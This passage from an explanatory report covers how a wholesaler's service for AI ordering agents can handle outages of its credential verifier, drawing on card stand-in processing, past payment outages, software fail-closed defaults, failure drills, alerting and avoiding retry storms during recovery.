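Orders with an unknown result also affect the agent's budget. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of a shared limit before each action and keeping the reservation until the result is known. If an agent is allowed 20 orders and three are unresolved, it has at most 17 left. Releasing those three reservations too early could let it place 23 orders, but holding them forever would block useful work. The service must check the remaining budget and reserve an order in a single step. Otherwise, two helper agents could both take the last one.

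### How card networks decide for an absent bank

Card payments are the best-documented precedent. When somebody pays by card, the shop's request travels through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card, and the bank approves or declines it. If the bank doesn't respond, the network approves or declines the request on its behalf. The industry calls this stand-in processing. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, the service is as old as Visa's network and covers every bank on the network.

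Each bank sets its own rules for stand-in approvals in advance. Paymentology's *STIP rules*, documentation from a card payment processor, lists limits on how often a customer may use a card, the size of each payment and the kind of spending allowed. These limits often differ from the everyday ones because stand-in approvals are riskier. They correspond closely to the wholesaler's action budget, $200 limit and table rows.

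The bank normally bears the loss if the network approves a payment within those limits and the customer turns out to have no money. The bank sets the limits, so it also pays for setting them too high. Shops that follow the rules can accept cards without worrying about the bank's outage.

Banks tend to set the limits low. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports that banks approve 93% of transactions when they are available, but the network approved only 67% in their place. Visa blames the banks' caution and their crude rules, which treated all accounts with the same leading card digits alike. At 101 million affected transactions a year, the difference is about 26 million extra refusals.

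Results varied widely in two outages in 2019. In January, a large Latin American bank was unavailable for three hours, and the network approved only 49% of transactions and declined 200,000. In February, a Canadian payment processor was out for eight hours, and the network declined all 600,000 transactions. A service with an elaborate system of limits can still fail closed if the limits are strict enough.

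Visa's remedy, launched in October 2020, is a model that predicts what the bank would have decided. Visa says that its predictions match the banks' decisions more than 95% of the time. A program that approved everything would match about 93% of the time, so the useful measure is how many of the bank's refusals the model would repeat. No model trained on past transactions can account for a customer reporting a card stolen ten minutes after the bank went down, so the partition problem remains.

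Payments can also continue when the shop itself loses its connection. From February 2027, Mastercard will require banks in Europe to issue cards that work offline, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard mandates offline payments in Europe*. The bank will set a spending limit of up to €200 per transaction, stored on the card's chip, and customers will need the card and its PIN. The scheme is meant for essentials such as food, fuel and medicine. It follows the blackout of April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, when an estimated 55 million people could not pay digitally.

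Estonia plans to restrict such payments by place as well, allowing them only at designated shops and fuel stations, according to ERR News' *Offline card payment capability coming to some stores, gas stations next year*. Both schemes allow the actions that must continue and limit the rest, as the wholesaler's table does.

The wholesaler is in a weaker position than a shop that takes cards, because the wholesaler itself bears the loss from a misused agent. The restaurant's bank or software supplier could change that by signing an offline limit into the agent's credential and promising to pay for misuse up to that amount. This would give the wholesaler good reason to admit the agent and the guarantor good reason to choose a sensible limit.

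### Two outages in which limits failed

A limit works only if it is enforced. On 12 October 2013, a routine test of backup power at the contractor Xerox went wrong and disrupted the cards that Americans use to buy food with government benefits. The outage affected 17 states. Many shops refused the cards, and families went home without groceries. Louisiana had an emergency procedure that let shops sell up to $50 of food per card, but Walmart stores in Springhill and Mansfield accepted cards without applying the limit, and shoppers emptied the shelves. The state's welfare department said that retailers who had ignored the procedure would have to pay for the excess.

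On 15 August 2023, a fault at the Bank of Ireland let customers withdraw or transfer more than their normal limits. The press reported that even customers with little or nothing in their accounts could withdraw or transfer up to €1,000. The news spread quickly on social media, queues formed at cash machines, and police went to some of the machines. The bank warned that it would charge every withdrawal to the customer's account.

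The limit in Louisiana was sound, but shop staff had to apply it and didn't. In Ireland the bank's own systems failed to apply the normal limits. The bank could at least identify each customer and treat the excess as a debt, while the shops in Louisiana had handed over food with nobody obvious to bill. The wholesaler should therefore build its limits into the software that accepts orders, so that nobody has to remember them, and keep a record that ties each order to a customer who has agreed to pay.

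In both cases, the people who took advantage were ordinary cardholders and bank customers, not thieves with stolen credentials, which also undermines an assumption behind the wholesaler's sums. If the wholesaler's regular customers learned that it wasn't checking credit during outages, they might take advantage too, and hundreds of agents could be misused. The wholesaler has to be able to afford a limit even if everybody uses all of it. At $1,600 each, 2,000 agents could cost it $3.2 million, though it could expect to recover much of that from customers it knows.

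### What common software does by default

Many services already have a rule for outages, but it is a software default that nobody there chose. The table lists the documented defaults of three widely used products.

| Software | What it does | Default if the check gets no answer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envoy, a proxy, with external authorisation | Asks another program whether to let each request through | Refuses with status 403 ("forbidden") | A setting admits the request |
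| Kubernetes, which manages programs on groups of computers, with admission webhooks | Asks another program before it creates or changes something | Refuses the change, after waiting 10 seconds | A setting ignores the failure |
| Amazon's application load balancer with its web firewall | Asks the firewall to inspect each request | Refuses with status 500 ("server error") | A setting forwards the request uninspected |

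All three fail closed, but a default can change between versions. An earlier test version of the Kubernetes feature ignored failures unless the operator chose otherwise, so a configuration that omitted the setting could fail open in the old version and closed in the new one. One product can also fail open in some cases and closed in others. When every server behind Amazon's load balancer fails its health check, the load balancer sends traffic to all of them, on the assumption that the health check is probably at fault.

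Failing closed in Kubernetes can prevent recovery from a crash. If the program that approves changes to a group of computers runs on those computers and crashes, restarting it is a change that needs its own approval. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to exempt the program from its own check.

These defaults have a further drawback for the wholesaler. Envoy sits in front of the ordering software, so if it refuses every request it can't check, it blocks cancellations and price enquiries along with large orders, and the ordering software can't apply the table. To use the table, the wholesaler has to set Envoy to let unchecked requests through and mark them, which Envoy can do by adding a header. The ordering software then applies the right rule to each one. However, any program behind Envoy that ignores the mark will fail open, so the wholesaler should list all such programs before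 it changes the setting.

### Rehearsing slow, absent and wrong answers

The code that handles a verifier's outage runs only during outages, so its mistakes can go unnoticed for years. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data on many computers. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. Wrong handling of errors that the software had correctly detected caused 92% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of them the mistake was trivial, such as an error handler that was empty or contained only a note to finish it later. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of them.

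None of those systems checked credentials, and the study covered only reported failures. If anything, the second limitation is more serious for a service that fails open by mistake, because people are unlikely to report being let in.

A drill can start with a tool that deliberately disrupts traffic between the service and the verifier. *ARACDE* (2026) used such a tool to test a database that asks an outside program for permission decisions. The design covers timeouts, malformed replies, crashes and broken network links. In every test, the database fell back on its built-in permissions and kept its own refusals in place, so no one gained unauthorized access.

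The outside program in that design can only add to the permissions the database grants. If it fails or someone takes control of it, nobody is locked out of what the database allows. But it also can't enforce a stop order against anyone who has access through the database, so a wholesaler that copied the design would have to keep its stored revocations in the inner layer.

Slow answers deserve a separate drill because they can do more harm than an immediate failure. At 100 orders a minute, a service that waits up to 30 seconds for each check will have 50 orders waiting at once if the verifier stops answering. If its software can handle only 40 requests at a time, those orders block everything else, including the website that human buyers use. With a two-second limit, only three or four orders would be waiting. A drill that only cuts the connection may miss this problem, because a refused connection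 fails at once.

To test how the service handles wrong answers, the testers can send it an empty key directory, a maintenance page with status 200, an old stop list with a valid signature, or "valid" for a credential they have revoked. The service can't detect every wrong answer, but the drill shows which of these it does detect.

Each row of the action table needs its own test under each fault. AegisAgent's guide claims that a test supports every row of its failure table, but it lists no test for several of the outages in that table, including an unavailable database and a full audit log. Judging by their names, its tests for an unreachable gateway may check only an ordinary refusal. An auditor should therefore ask to see the drill's results as well as the table.

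The wholesaler could also keep a permanent test agent with a revoked credential. The agent would try to place an order in every drill and at random times in between. If an order ever goes through, the service is failing open. Revoking a second test agent's credential while the link is down would show how long a stop order takes to work once the link is back.

Drills carry some risk; the 2013 benefit-card outage began with one. It is sensible to start with a small share of the traffic at a quiet hour and to have a tested way to stop the drill immediately.

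### Raising the alarm and checking again afterwards

Customers soon complain when a service fails closed, but a service that fails open looks normal from outside, so it needs an alarm. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, requires the system to record when it is working in a reduced mode, so that nobody mistakes this for normal operation. Envoy and Kubernetes both count the requests they admitted because a check could not be completed, so an operator only has to connect that count to an alarm.

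The wholesaler might log every unanswered check and alert an employee whenever more than 1% of the checks in a minute go unanswered. The alert should include the time the grace period ends. An employee who learns at noon that the service will start refusing agents at 14:00 has two hours to warn the largest customers and call in colleagues to answer the phones.

Card companies report stand-in decisions to the bank afterwards. IsDown's *STIPs on the Visa network* (2025) records that in October 2025 a change at Visa cut off North American payment traffic to Marqeta, which processes cards for other businesses. Visa's network made some of the decisions during the fault. After Visa reversed the change, Marqeta told its customers to expect an unusual number of stand-in reports, because the payments attempted during the fault were now coming through.

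The wholesaler has to produce the equivalent list itself. In the three-hour example, it accepted 15,000 orders during the grace period. Those orders came from at most 2,000 agents, so it needs at most 2,000 checks afterwards. It should begin with the agents whose goods are about to ship.

The wholesaler should ask the verifier when each revocation took effect, as well as whether the credential is valid now. If a restaurant revoked its credential at 13:10, the wholesaler should cancel everything the agent ordered after that and hasn't received. It should also check orders from shortly before 13:10, because the theft must have happened before the restaurant noticed it. If the goods have gone, the wholesaler can at least use the record to work out what the outage cost and correct its limits.

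### Recovering without a second outage

A verifier is most likely to fail again just after it comes back, as the overloaded database in Google's largest affected region showed. Suppose 1,000 services like the wholesaler share a verifier that can answer 50,000 queries a minute. Each service has 2,000 agents and each verdict lasts 60 minutes, so the services normally send a total of 33,333 queries a minute. After a three-hour outage, every verdict has expired. If all the services refresh everything at once, they send two million queries, which the verifier needs 40 minutes to answer.

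Most of those queries then time out, and the services send them again. The repeated queries can keep the verifier overloaded even after the original rush has passed, because the extra load causes more timeouts, which lead to more repeated queries. If each query times out once and the service repeats it, the normal 33,333 queries a minute become 66,667, which is more than the verifier can handle.

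Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A system in this state stays overloaded after the trigger has gone, and usually recovers only when somebody restarts the system or sharply reduces its load. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations and found that retries helped to sustain more than half of them. They also attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud over a decade to this pattern. Both papers rely largely on incidents that companies chose to describe in public, so they can't show how common the pattern is overall.

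Lengthening and randomising the delays between retries helps, but it doesn't reduce the two million queries. The verifier can protect itself by immediately rejecting queries it has no capacity to answer, which takes much less work than answering them too late. Services can cap retries at, say, a tenth of their normal queries, so the total can't exceed 36,667 a minute.

Services can also spread the refreshes over an hour, so that two million queries come to 33,333 a minute, the normal load. But some honest agents would then have to wait almost an hour longer for their first check. A signed stop list removes most of that wait. The wholesaler first downloads the list in a single request and blocks any of its 2,000 agents that appear on it. It can then let the others order within their limits while it refreshes their verdicts one by one over the next hour.
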